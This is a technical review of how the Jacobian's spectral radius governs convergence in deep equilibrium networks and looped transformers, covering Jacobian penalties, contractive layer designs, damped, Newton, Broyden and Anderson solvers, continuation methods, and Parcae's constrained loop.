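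Silva checked the estimator on a variant whose layer ignores its own state. With a damping factor of 0.25, the Jacobian of each solver step is then exactly 0.75 times the identity, and the estimator returned 0.75 for all five trained models. This is a useful check of the code, but it is easy to pass because every vector is an eigenvector of such a matrix.

A correct estimate of ρ can still be taken at a state that is not a fixed point. Park and Kang (2026), in *Mutual Equilibrium*, train a model with two coupled states, such as one for an image and one for a text, and read its output after ten damped steps. At that point, the ρ of the undamped layer ranged from 0.965 to 1.689 across five datasets. The highest value came from SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from an image. When they continued to 300 steps on this task, the relative residual fell from 0.011 to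 0.0044, but the state moved by 4.5 times its own length and accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 53.2%. The value 1.689 therefore describes a state where the iteration had not converged. It also describes the undamped layer, although the solver took damped steps. A published value of ρ is hard to interpret without the residual and the exact map it was computed for.

### The Jacobian penalty

Bai and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps the Jacobian small. Penalising ρ directly would require many Jacobian products at each training step, so they use a larger quantity that is cheaper to estimate:

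ρ(J) ≤ ‖J‖ ≤ ‖J‖_F

The second inequality holds because ‖J‖_F² is the sum of all the squared singular values, including the largest, ‖J‖².

A method due to Hutchinson estimates the Frobenius norm from random vectors. Let ε be a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. Coordinate j of εᵀJ is the sum of ε_i J_ij over i. When one squares this sum and averages over ε, the cross terms vanish and leave the sum of J_ij² over i. Adding up the coordinates gives

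E‖εᵀJ‖² = ‖J‖_F²

One random vector therefore gives an unbiased estimate, at about the cost of one step of the backward iteration. The total loss is

L_total = L + γ‖εᵀJ‖²/d

where L is the original loss, d is the number of state coordinates and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A single random vector is usually enough. For the network of width 1,000 with hard-tanh at its threshold, the typical error in the estimated ‖J‖_F² is about 9%, and averaging over a batch of inputs reduces it further. Because the penalty can reduce accuracy, Bai and colleagues apply it in only a random fraction of training steps, 35% on WikiText-103 and 5% on CIFAR-10.

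An earlier penalty based on the column sums of J has been criticised because these sums can be small even when the spectral radius is large. For example, the matrix [[2, −2], [−2, 2]] has column sums of zero but an eigenvalue of 4.

The Frobenius norm, however, is a very loose bound on ρ. In the hard-tanh network at its threshold, ρ is 1, the operator norm is about 2.7 and the Frobenius norm is about 32. Using the Frobenius norm to guarantee ρ < 1 in the DEQ-Transformer would require an average squared singular value below 1/110,000. The bound is even looser for the language model because each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. This makes J block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks, which link each position to itself. The blocks that link different positions increase the Frobenius norm but do not affect ρ.

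Dividing by d makes the penalty the average squared singular value, which is r² in the threshold calculation for Gaussian and orthogonal weights. The penalty is therefore a good estimate of ρ² when the Jacobian resembles a random matrix, even though ‖J‖_F is a poor bound. Trained Jacobians may not resemble random matrices. If J multiplied one direction by 10 and all others by zero, ρ would be 10, but with d = 110,000 the penalty would be only 0.0009 before multiplication by γ.

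Whether the penalty limits ρ is therefore an empirical question. Bai and colleagues tracked the average ρ on validation data over the first 100,000 training steps on WikiText-103, using power iteration. They show the results as curves without tabulating the values. The penalty kept ρ under control with few solver steps, while ρ exploded in the unpenalised model with a similar number. The other results are easier to compare:

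| Model on WikiText-103 | Perplexity | Solver steps | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 24.1 | – | 1 |
| DEQ, no penalty | 24.0 | 30 | 3.1 |
| Same DEQ, stopped early in testing | 29.2 | 12 | 3.1 |
| DEQ trained with fewer steps | 26.0 | 20 | 2.2 |
| DEQ trained with still fewer steps | diverged | 15 | – |
| DEQ with penalty | 24.9 | 12 | 1.5 |
| DEQ with penalty, no final normalization | 24.5 | 14 | 1.6 |

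The penalty halved the training time and raised perplexity by 0.9 points. Stopping the unpenalised model after 12 steps raised perplexity by 5.2 points, so the penalised model comes closer to its fixed point in that many steps. With the penalty, the version without a final normalization no longer diverged. Training memory rose from 3.9 to 4.8 GB, still about half of Transformer-XL's 9.0 GB.

Image classifiers also needed fewer solver steps but became slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the number of steps fell from 17 to 6 and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.1%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the smaller of two models needed 14 steps instead of 27, and its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%.

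Even with the penalty, the Jacobian norm kept growing slowly, so Bai and colleagues increased γ during training on WikiText-103 and ImageNet. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, did not help. With a decay of 10⁻⁶, the DEQ-Transformer began to diverge after 50,000 steps, and its perplexity rose above 500. They explain that the Jacobian also depends on nonlinear parts such as attention, which weight decay does not directly control. Normalization is probably another reason weight decay failed, because it cancels any uniform shrinking of the weights that feed it.

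### Building the limit into the layer

A penalty discourages a large Jacobian but does not guarantee a small one. Sato instead redesigns the layer of a multiscale DEQ, an image model that solves for its state at several resolutions at once. In the new design, one step can multiply the distance between any two states by at most L, an adjustable limit. If L is below 1, the layer is a contraction, so forward and backward iteration converge for every input.

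Multiplying and adding the limits of the layer's parts gives the limit for the whole layer. Sato caps the operator norm of each convolution, gives ReLU a slope below 1, and replaces residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, with weighted averages of the two. The largest change is to group normalization, which subtracts the mean of a group of features and divides by their standard deviation. If the features are nearly equal, the division can amplify small differences by a factor of about 300, depending on a small constant that prevents division by zero, so Sato's version only subtracts the mean.

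The results on CIFAR-10, including a rerun of the Jacobian penalty, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Forward steps in testing | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale DEQ | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1× |
| With Jacobian penalty | 91.86% | 7.0 | 2.22× |
| New design, L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28× |
| New design, L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33× |
| New design, L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75× |
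| L = 1.0 design, group normalization restored | 92.78% | 18.0 | 0.95× |
| L = 1.0 design, no cap on convolutions | 91.94% | 3.7 | 3.42× |

The comparison with the Jacobian penalty is uncertain, since the rerun scored 1.2 percentage points lower than Bai and colleagues had reported. The last two rows are more informative. Restoring group normalization removed the entire speed gain, while removing the cap on the convolutions slightly improved both speed and accuracy. So in this model, normalization slowed convergence more than the size of the convolution weights did. This is consistent with the DEQ-Transformer's need for a final normalization, which helps a fixed point to exist by keeping the state bounded but does not limit the slope there.

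L is also a loose upper bound. If the four resolutions exchanged no information, the step that mixes them would leave the state unchanged, so its true factor would be 1, but Sato's formula would still give 2. This helps explain why models with L well above 1 still converged better than the original.

### Slow convergence as depth

Bai and colleagues interpret the growth of ρ during training as a tendency to learn "deeper" networks. When ρ is close to 1, the effects of early steps persist, and the output can depend on a long chain of operations. Training would then tend to increase ρ if the network benefits from depth.

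Some tasks need many steps. A convolution with a 5 × 5 window carries information two pixels further each time it is applied, so six steps cover only 12 pixels in each direction. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason the penalty could not reduce the number of steps as far on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Salvatori and Forasassi add that the number of iterations depends on the difficulty of the input as well as the contraction rate.

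However, limiting ρ reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, which would be surprising if training raised ρ mainly to gain depth. A model trained with a moderate penalty reached 85.8% accuracy after one solver step, 92.7% after three and 93.1% after six. Sato's network with L = 0.03 shrinks every difference between states at least 33-fold per step, so it has almost no iterative depth, yet it lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. In a toy problem, Bai and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional curve with a 200-parameter DEQ. The model learned almost the same curve with and without the penalty, but the unpenalised layer was much steeper, with no visible benefit, and its iterates zigzagged towards the solution.

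A linear model shows that ρ can grow when depth is useless. Dandapanthula and Ramdas study the scalar DEQ y = θ₁·x + θ₂y, trained to match a linear function ξ·x with the squared error. Its output is θ₁·x/(1 − θ₂). Multiplying both θ₁ and 1 − θ₂ by the same factor leaves this output unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the quantity

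‖θ₁‖² + (1 − θ₂)² = R²

therefore stays constant. The parameters move on a sphere around the point θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1.

This also explains why the Jacobian θ₂ never reaches 1, where the model is undefined. At θ₂ = 1 on this sphere, θ₁ has length R, so the output and the error would be infinite, but gradient flow never increases the error. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that gradient flow converges to a perfect fit from any start with θ₂ ≠ 1, provided the inputs vary in every direction. They also prove that gradient descent converges with small enough steps.

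The conserved quantity determines where training ends. Every perfect fit has θ₁ = αξ and θ₂ = 1 − α for some α. Starting with all parameters at zero gives R = 1, and training ends at

θ₂ = 1 − 1/√(1 + ‖ξ‖²)

This is 0.29 for a target of length 1, 0.68 for length 3 and 0.90 for length 10. The target needs no recurrence, since θ₁ = ξ with θ₂ = 0 fits it perfectly. Gradient descent raises θ₂ anyway, because a larger θ₂ amplifies the output. Amplification, rather than depth, could therefore plausibly explain why the spectral radius grows in larger networks.

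Training can also end at a perfect fit that forward iteration cannot reach. For example, if θ₂ starts at 0 and θ₁ starts with length 3, training on a target of length 1 leads to θ₂ = −1.24, where forward iteration fails to converge because |θ₂| > 1.

Training does not always raise ρ. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also fit y = σ(θ₁·x + θ₂y) to a target σ(ξ·x), where σ is a smooth nonlinear activation such as tanh. If gradient flow starts close enough to the solution, it converges to θ₁ = ξ and θ₂ = 0, so the recurrence disappears. With a nonlinear activation, a change in θ₁ can no longer compensate for a change in θ₂.

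### Keeping the Jacobian within a range

Park and Kang penalise a Jacobian that is too small as well as one that is too large. With n for their estimate of the Jacobian norm, the penalty is

max(0, n − 0.9)² + max(0, 0.7 − n)²

which is zero when n lies between 0.7 and 0.9. They argue that a very small ρ makes the fixed point too easy to reach, so the model gains nothing from iterating. They also warn that the output could become almost independent of the input.

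A small ρ alone does not imply the second concern. If J is zero, a single application of the layer gives the fixed point, which can still depend strongly on the input. But a network can also reach a small ρ by saturating. If every hard-tanh unit is clipped, both J and the gradient with respect to the recurrent weights are zero, so training cannot improve those weights. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) draws a general distinction between the Jacobian with respect to the state and the Jacobian with respect to the parameters. Keeping I − J safely invertible does not ensure that changing the weights can produce the required changes in the predictions.

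Park and Kang's ablations all keep the lower limit of 0.7, so it is unclear how much the limit helps. Iterating improved accuracy modestly on VQA v2, a set of questions about images, from 62.4% with one step to 63.1% with ten.

The penalty also failed to keep ρ in the intended range, since all five measured values were above 0.9. This is probably because of how n was estimated. In one run, the layer became the identity map and n was 1.000. The Frobenius norm of the identity is √d, so the estimate must divide by the size of the state, as the penalty of Bai and colleagues does. The estimate then measures an average stretch, which places no upper bound on ρ.

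The identity run shows that such a penalty can be too weak to stop a model from learning the identity map. Park and Kang also penalise the residual, which is zero at every state for the identity map. On VQA v2, the model learned this map, and its accuracy was only 54.3%, compared with 63.3% without the residual penalty. The norm n was 1.000, which was too large, but with their weight of 0.5 the range penalty added only 0.005 to the loss.

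## Solving for the fixed point when the spectral radius exceeds one

When ρ is above 1, forward iteration moves away from the fixed point, but another solver may still find it. The critical weight scales calculated for random networks therefore apply only to forward iteration.

### Damping

The cheapest change is to move only part of the way to the layer's output:

z_{t+1} = (1 − α)z_t + αf(z_t, x)

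With α = 1 this is forward iteration. For any other positive α the fixed points are the same, but the Jacobian of a step becomes (1 − α)I + αJ, so each eigenvalue λ of J turns into

μ = 1 − α(1 − λ)

Expanding the square gives |μ|² = 1 − 2α(1 − Re λ) + α²|1 − λ|², where Re λ is the real part. This is below 1 exactly when

α < 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|²

If every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, every bound is positive, and any α below the smallest of them makes the fixed point locally stable. If some real part is 1 or more, no positive α does. Two eigenvalues of the same size can therefore behave quite differently:

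| α | λ = −1.5 becomes | λ = 1.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Shorter steps stop the iteration from overshooting when λ = −1.5, but when λ = 1.5 each step points away from the fixed point, so shorter steps only slow the divergence. A negative step size α would reverse the direction, but it would also destabilise every mode whose eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

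*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) derives this bound for looped transformers. It was already known for belief propagation, an algorithm that estimates probabilities by passing messages around a graph until they settle. *Loopy Belief Propagation, Bethe Free Energy and Graph Zeta Function* (2011) proves that some amount of damping makes a fixed point locally stable exactly when every eigenvalue has real part below 1, assuming that none has absolute value exactly 1. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) describes the same result in the complex plane, where the eigenvalues must lie inside the unit disc without damping but can lie anywhere to the left of the vertical line through 1 with it.

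Damping can also give convergence from every starting point. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* works through the example x = tanh(−2x + u), where the slope of the right-hand side in x can be as large as 2 in absolute value. With α = 1/2, the slope of the damped update lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so each step at least halves the error for every input u.

Damped iteration can converge slowly. With an eigenvalue of 0.9 + 2i, it converges only if α is below 0.05, and even the best choice, about 0.025, needs roughly 1,800 steps per decimal digit of accuracy.

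### Why damping does not move the threshold for Gaussian weights

Damped iteration requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have a real part below 1, the same condition as stability in continuous time. In a wide Gaussian network, the disc of eigenvalues reaches a real part of 1 at the same weight scale where forward iteration becomes unstable, so damping leaves the thresholds in the running example at √V = 1.72 for hard-tanh and 2.54 for tanh. At width 1,000, damping might raise the threshold by a percent or so if the outermost eigenvalues are complex or negative.

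*The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* calculates the Jacobian's spectrum at the fixed points of a wide tanh network in the chaotic phase. The spectral radius is always above 1, so damping cannot stabilise any of these fixed points.

Symmetric weights need more care. In a linear network, the eigenvalues run from −2√V to 2√V, so damping again fails as soon as forward iteration does. With tanh or hard-tanh it does better. Write y for z − x and b for Wx, as before, let G be the convex function whose derivative is the inverse of φ, and define the energy

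E(y) = G(y) − ½yᵀWy − bᵀy

If −m is the most negative eigenvalue of W and α is below 2/(1 + m), each damped step lowers E by at least a fixed multiple of the squared residual. E has a lower bound, so the residual goes to zero. For a wide symmetric matrix, m is about 2√V, so at √V = 1.5 any α below 0.5 is enough. Damping therefore removes the two-state cycles of symmetric networks. It cannot stabilize a fixed point whose spectrum extends past 1, but it still leads to another fixed point, and there may be many of these at large weight scales.

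### Newton, Broyden and Anderson

Newton's method uses the Jacobian to choose both the direction and the length of the step. At the current state z it replaces the layer by its linear approximation and solves that exactly:

z_new = z + (I − J)^(-1)(f(z, x) − z)

For the linear unit with w = 2 and x = 1, starting at 0, Newton's method gives 0 + 1/(1 − 2) = −1, the exact solution, in one step. For a nonlinear layer, the method recomputes J and repeats the step. Near a solution, each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, provided I − J is invertible there. But J has N² entries, and a direct solve takes on the order of N³ operations, which is infeasible for a DEQ-Transformer whose Jacobian has 12 billion entries.

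Broyden's method avoids computing J. It keeps an estimate B of the inverse Jacobian of f(z, x) − z and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with B = −I, which makes the first step the same as forward iteration.
2. Compare the change in the state with the change in f(z, x) − z that it caused.
3. Adjust B by a rank-one matrix so that it reproduces this observation, and take the next step with the new B.

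On the same linear unit, the first step goes from 0 to 1, and f(z, x) − z rises from 1 to 2. B becomes 1, so the second step goes to 1 − 2 = −1, which is the fixed point. Each update to B requires storing two more vectors as long as the state, so 30 steps on a state of 110,000 coordinates add 6.6 million numbers per sequence. Bai and colleagues call this a hidden cost, because the solver needs the memory at inference as well as during training. Their Jacobian penalty reduced the number of solver steps, which more than halved memory use at inference.

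Anderson acceleration combines earlier states instead. Pollock and Rebholz (2019), in *Anderson acceleration for contractive and noncontractive operators*, set out the algorithm for a memory of m earlier steps:

1. Compute the residual vector f(z, x) − z at the current state.
2. Find weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the last m + 1 residual vectors is as short as possible.
3. Form the same weighted sum of the states, and add β times the combined residual vector, where β is a damping factor between 0 and 1.

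For the linear unit, the first two states, 0 and 1, have residuals 1 and 2. Weights of 2 and −1 make the weighted sum of the residuals zero, and applying the same weights to the states gives the fixed point, −1.

### Full memory and GMRES

Anderson acceleration reaches the exact answer because its second step finds the combination of states with the smallest residual. It can do this in a linear network because the residual vector of a weighted sum of states is the same weighted sum of their residual vectors. If the method starts at zero and keeps every earlier state, it searches all combinations of x, Wx, W²x and so on. GMRES, a standard solver for linear systems, minimises the residual over the same set. *Anderson Acceleration for Fixed-Point Iterations* shows that the two methods are "essentially equivalent" on linear problems. They are not fully equivalent because Anderson acceleration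 breaks down if the smallest residual fails to fall at some step, while GMRES can continue.

Forward iteration also combines these vectors, but every coefficient is 1. GMRES computes the coefficients instead, so the size of the eigenvalues does not determine whether it succeeds. If I − W is invertible, some combination of at most N of these vectors solves the equation exactly. For the network with 0.5 and −2 on its diagonal, where forward iteration diverges, two vectors are enough.

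A wide random network is much harder. *GMRES, pseudospectra, and Crouzeix's conjecture for shifted and scaled Ginibre matrices* (2023) shows that for complex Gaussian matrices the residual has an exactly computable limit as N grows, when the input is independent of the matrix. A short calculation gives the limit for z = Wz + x. The vectors x, Wx, W²x, … are nearly orthogonal, and each has V times the squared length of the one before. The smallest residual after k steps, relative to the length of x, is therefore

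(1 + V^(-1) + V^(-2) + … + V^(-k))^(-1/2)

At √V = 0.9, full-memory Anderson acceleration reduces the residual to 0.053 after 20 steps, compared with 0.12 for forward iteration. The ratio between the two residuals stays below three however many steps one takes. At √V = 1.1, the Anderson residual levels off at 0.42 and can fall much further only when the number of steps becomes comparable to the width. Full-memory Anderson acceleration can therefore in principle solve a linear Gaussian network past its threshold, but it makes little progress in 30 steps at width 1,000. It does much better when only a few eigenvalues lie outside the unit circle and the rest are small, because it can cancel each outlier with about one extra step.

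The same paper also includes the known result that eigenvalues alone do not determine how fast GMRES converges. For any set of eigenvalues and any non-increasing sequence of residual norms before the final step, there is a matrix with those eigenvalues and an input for which GMRES produces that sequence.

Practical versions of Anderson acceleration keep only a few earlier states. De Sterck, He and Krzysik (2021) prove that, on a linear problem, k steps of these versions cannot give a smaller residual than k steps of full GMRES.

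For nonlinear layers, Pollock and Rebholz bound the next residual by θ(1 − β + κβ) times the current one, plus higher-order terms. κ bounds how much the layer can stretch a small change, and θ, at most 1, is the factor by which the best weights shorten the latest residual vector. With κ = 2 and β = 1, the leading term is smaller than the current residual only if θ is below 1/2. θ is not guaranteed to stay below 1/2 at every step, so the theory explains why the method often converges on such problems but doesn't prove that it will.

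| Solver | Extra storage | Solves z = Wz + x when | Nonlinear guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward iteration | none | ρ(W) < 1 | near z* if ρ(J) < 1 |
| Damped iteration | none | all real parts below 1, α small | near z* under the same condition on J |
| Newton | J, or products with it | I − W is invertible | near z* if I − J is invertible |
| Broyden | two vectors per step | I − W is invertible | near z*, with a good first estimate B |
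| Anderson | states and residuals of the last m + 1 steps | I − W is invertible, with full memory and no stall | limited when the layer is not a contraction |

### The condition that replaces ρ < 1

Newton's method and, in principle, its relatives require I − J to be invertible, meaning that 1 is not an eigenvalue of J. In practice I − J must also be well conditioned. Let K be the norm of (I − J)^(-1). Near the fixed point, the error is at most about K times the norm of the residual f(z, x) − z, so a small residual is good evidence that z is close to the fixed point only if K is moderate. If J is [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]], both eigenvalues are 0.1 away from 1, but K is about 500 because J is non-normal. For a wide linear Gaussian network past its threshold, K is typically of order N.

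K also affects how close to the solution Newton's method has to start. If H bounds the layer's second derivatives, the error after each step is at most about ½KH times the square of the previous error. With K = 10 and H = 2, an error of 0.01 falls to at most about 0.001, then 10⁻⁵, then 10⁻⁹. The bound guarantees that the error will shrink only when the starting error is below about 0.1.

The equation z = tanh(2z) shows what happens farther away. Starting from 0.2, forward iteration converges to about 0.96. Newton's method instead gives −0.053, 0.0008 and −3 × 10⁻⁹, converging to the unstable fixed point at zero. Starting from 0.44, where the slope of tanh(2z) is 1.002 and I − J is almost zero, Newton's method jumps to about −137 and then converges to about −0.96.

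The backward pass solves a linear system with the transpose of I − J, so K limits the accuracy of the gradient too.

### Following a fixed point from a known start

Continuation avoids the problem of a bad starting guess. It begins with an input for which a fixed point is known, changes the input gradually to the one of interest, and follows the fixed point as it moves. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, published in September 2026, turns this into an algorithm with a guaranteed accuracy and cost, even where the layer is not a contraction. The user must supply:

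- a fixed point for the first input;
- a bound K on the norm of (I − J)^(-1) in a tube of known radius around the path;
- a bound B on how fast the layer's output changes as the input moves along its path;
- a bound H on how fast J changes with the state in the tube;
- a region that contains the path and has no fixed points on its boundary.

The fixed point then moves at a speed of at most KB. The algorithm divides the path into stages short enough that the previous answer is a safe starting point for the next Newton corrections. Apart from rounding, each correction cuts the error to at most a quarter of its previous value. If the tube is wide enough, about 8K²BH stages suffice. That is 1,600 stages when K = 10, B = 1 and H = 2, and 16 million when K = 1,000 with the same B and H. The total computation is polynomial in the length of the problem's description and the number of accurate bits,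 provided that the bounds, the reciprocal of the tube's radius and the computation per evaluation are polynomial.

The Lean 4 proof checker has verified the tracker and the rest of the quantitative core. A conventional written proof covers the automatic assembly of local certificates along a path. If a certificate fails, the algorithm returns "inconclusive", and a fixed point may or may not exist.

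The basic version fails at a fold, where two fixed points merge and J has an eigenvalue of 1. An extension tracks the curve of fixed points by arc length, so the input can reverse direction. The paper's example is x = tanh(2x + u), which has folds at x = ±0.71. Starting from x = −0.8, the extended method passed both folds and reached the chosen solution, x = 0.788, at u = −0.51. A simple sweep of u to the same value ended at x = −0.986. Both solutions had nearly zero residual, so the residual could not be used to identify the intended one. The run used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it was not itself certified.

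For a tanh network of width 1,000 with √V = 3, one could start from an input with standard deviation 2, where forward iteration should converge, and lower the standard deviation to 1, where iteration should not converge. As the standard deviation falls, the disc of eigenvalues grows to cover the point 1, so folds are likely. K is large near folds, so the certificates there require a lot of computation.

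### Using a fixed point that the iteration would leave

If the fixed point is unique, its instability under forward iteration is only a computational problem. Networks that satisfy the monotone condition have a unique fixed point, so every solver that succeeds returns the same output, and the model is a well-defined function of its input.

Without uniqueness, the equation does not fully specify the model. For z = tanh(2z), the output can be 0, 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the solver and the starting state. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* reports finding about 40,000 fixed points in a single random tanh network of 100 units with a fixed input, using a Newton-like root-finder from random starts. The paper also identifies weight scales at which exponentially many fixed points exist although the network is not chaotic. A root-finder might therefore return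 an unstable solution even where the network's own dynamics would settle. Because different solvers can return different fixed points, a model trained with one solver may not work with another.

A fixed point that a root-finder returns when the spectral radius exceeds one also cannot be interpreted as the output of an infinitely deep network with tied weights. In the chaotic phase, the fixed points are always closer to the origin than the moving state is, so running the layer for longer would not bring the state to the root-finder's answer.

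When a real eigenvalue λ has magnitude above one, its sign determines whether the fixed point moves with or against a small change in the layer's output. A change along the eigenvector shifts the fixed point by 1/(1 − λ) times that change. The factor is 0.4 for λ = −1.5 and −2 for λ = 1.5, so the response is reversed in the second case. In the linear unit with w = 2, raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from −1 to −1.1, although both the weight and the input are positive. Implicit differentiation gives the correct gradient for both eigenvalues, but damped iteration could reach only the fixed point with λ = −1.5.

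Bai and colleagues argue that DEQs probably should not have to satisfy ρ < 1, since this could limit what they can represent. Unstable solutions are useful in other fields. For example, Pollock and Rebholz use Anderson acceleration to compute steady fluid flows at speeds where a real flow would start to oscillate. In their problem, the equations and the choice to look for a steady solution are independent of the solver. A DEQ's layer, however, is trained using whatever states its solver returns, so the solver is effectively part of the model unless the fixed point is unique.

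## Spectral radius in looped transformers

A looped transformer applies a shared stack of transformer blocks repeatedly instead of using a root-finder. Each pass is one step of forward iteration, so the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian determines whether the state converges once it is near a fixed point.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, study a common design with three parts:

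1. A prelude of ordinary transformer layers converts the input text into one vector per token. Together these vectors form e.
2. The loop starts from a random state h_0, and each pass computes a new state from the current state and e.
3. After T passes, a coda of further ordinary layers converts the final state into predictions.

Supplying e again at every pass is called input injection. The number of weights does not depend on T, so extra passes add only computation. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan et al., 2026) cites a comparison between a 12-layer block applied twice and 24 separate layers. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but had worse perplexity (7.90 against 7.40). T is often drawn at random during training so that the model also works with fewer or more passes.

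### The linear part of the loop

Looped transformers can be hard to train. The state can grow enormously, and the loss then jumps or never recovers. Prairie and colleagues trace this to a small part of the network.

A transformer block adds its results to its input. If the block receives W₁h + W₂e, its output is therefore W₁h + W₂e plus whatever its attention and feed-forward layers contribute. With Ā for W₁, B̄ for W₂ and R for that contribution, one pass is

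h_{t+1} = Āh_t + B̄e + R(h_t, e)

This equation is exact. Prairie and colleagues then drop R, which leaves a linear network with weight matrix Ā. The network converges from every starting state if and only if ρ(Ā) < 1.

Two older designs do not ensure that ρ(Ā) stays below 1. Some models add e to the state, which makes Ā the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of 1. Without R, the state would grow by e at every pass, like the single unit with w = 1. Other models join h and e into one vector and multiply it by a learned matrix, so Ā can become arbitrarily large. When Prairie and colleagues trained models with such a learned matrix at several learning rates, ρ(Ā) reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the runs that converged.

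Their own model, Parcae, uses a diagonal Ā with entries

Ā_ii = exp(−Δ_i·exp(a_i))

where a_i is a free parameter and Δ_i is a learned positive step size. Every entry lies between 0 and 1. With Δ_i = 1, for example, a_i = 0 gives 0.37 and a_i = −3 gives 0.95. The spectral radius of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so ρ(Ā) is below 1 whatever the optimizer does.

Parcae trained at every learning rate tested, up to five times the highest rate at which the older design worked:

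| Learning rate | Older design | Older design, normalized state | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | converges | converges | converges |
| 0.0004 | diverges | converges | converges |
| 0.0006 | diverges | diverges | converges |
| 0.0008 | diverges | diverges | converges |
| 0.001 | diverges | diverges | converges |

A high learning rate can enlarge many parts of a network, so the large ρ(Ā) in the failed runs might be a side effect of the learning rate rather than the cause of the failures. An ablation gives stronger evidence that Ā matters. A looped model built from a 140-million-parameter transformer diverged in training, but with the constrained Ā it reached a loss of 2.97 at eight passes. Two further changes, to the sampling of T and the scale of e, lowered the loss only to 2.95, though they helped greatly when the model ran for a single pass. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect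 of limiting ρ(Ā), because the constrained Ā is also diagonal, which prevents it from mixing channels (the coordinates of each token's vector).

Buehlmaier reproduced the instability in a character-level model of width 24, with one unconstrained number in place of Ā. At the two highest learning rates, this number rose to 1.20 and 1.84, and the length of the final state reached 325 and 9,570, compared with 4 at the lowest rate. The loss remained finite because a final normalization rescales the state before the model makes its prediction, so an exploding state may not show up in the loss curve.

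Prairie and colleagues use "spectral norm" and "spectral radius" interchangeably, and at one point define ρ as the spectral norm. The two are equal for Parcae's diagonal Ā, as they are for any normal matrix, but they can differ for the older design's full matrix. For example, a wide Gaussian Ā with a spectral norm of 1.5 has a spectral radius of only about 0.75, so its linear part is stable. The caption to their plot of the diverging runs refers to the spectral radius, which is the right quantity for the linear network.

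### An exploding state with a stable Ā

An early version of Parcae with 1.3 billion parameters trained smoothly for about 150,000 steps. Then the loss spiked and the state exploded, although the operator norms of Ā and B̄ had stayed stable throughout. Prairie and colleagues examined the saved checkpoints and found that the state jumped on the first pass through the loop and hardly grew on later ones. The cause was a layer in the prelude, outside the loop, that had begun to produce very large outputs, which the injection passed into the loop.

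In the linear network, a limit on ρ(Ā) cannot prevent a large e from producing a large state, because the fixed point, (I − Ā)^(-1)B̄e, is proportional to e. If e grows a hundredfold, so does the fixed point, while the rate of convergence stays the same. Normalizing e solved the problem. Distinguishing this kind of explosion from a diverging iteration requires checking whether the state keeps growing from pass to pass.

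In the same investigation, the operator norm of the matrix that follows the loop grew considerably during training, but this was a false alarm because the matrix amplified the actual states only slightly. The states evidently had only a small component in the direction that the matrix amplifies most.

### What a bound on Ā guarantees

Dropping R removes most of the network. The Jacobian of a full pass is

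J = Ā + ∂R/∂h

and its two terms can reinforce or cancel each other. In one dimension, the map h → 0.5h − 3tanh(h) has a linear factor of 0.5, but its slope at the fixed point 0 is −2.5. Its iterates stay bounded and end up alternating between about 1.92 and −1.92. The map h → 1.2h − 0.5tanh(h) has a linear factor above 1 but a slope of 0.7 at zero. Starts near zero converge, while starts beyond ±2.46 grow without bound.

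A bound on Ā does rule out unlimited growth. Buehlmaier proves this for a variant of Parcae in which layer normalization rescales everything that enters R. The contribution of R then has some maximum length M, however large the state is. If a < 1 is the largest entry of Ā, then

‖h_{t+1}‖ ≤ a‖h_t‖ + M

and the length of the state can never settle above M/(1 − a). A pass maps the ball of that radius into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it contains a fixed point, though the iteration need not reach it.

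In *Looped World Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same diagonal Ā in a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions, and describe stability as "guaranteed". If R is bounded, the state is guaranteed to stay bounded, but not to settle.

### Measured spectra of small loops

To find out whether the loop settles, Buehlmaier computed the full Jacobian of small untrained networks with a width of 32 and 16 tokens. All entries of Ā had the same value, called the carry, and each value had ten random initializations. In this table, the number of passes per decimal digit follows from the average ρ(J), and the operator norms come from one of the networks:

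| Carry | Average ρ(J) | Passes per decimal digit | Operator norm of J | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.841 | 13 | 1.74 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.896 | 21 | 1.48 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.947 | 42 | 1.30 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 87 | 1.04 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 191 | 1.02 | 2 of 10 |

At every fixed point that Buehlmaier verified in these networks, the operator norm was above 1 and the spectral radius ρ(J) was below 1, so an error can grow for a few passes before it dies out. A spectral radius below 1 was expected, because these fixed points were found by forward iteration, which almost never settles at an unstable one. The more informative results are that ρ(J) was so close to 1 and that some networks did not settle at all. After 20,000 passes, the relative residuals of those networks were still between 0.0001 and 0.1, even though their carry satisfied Parcae's constraint.

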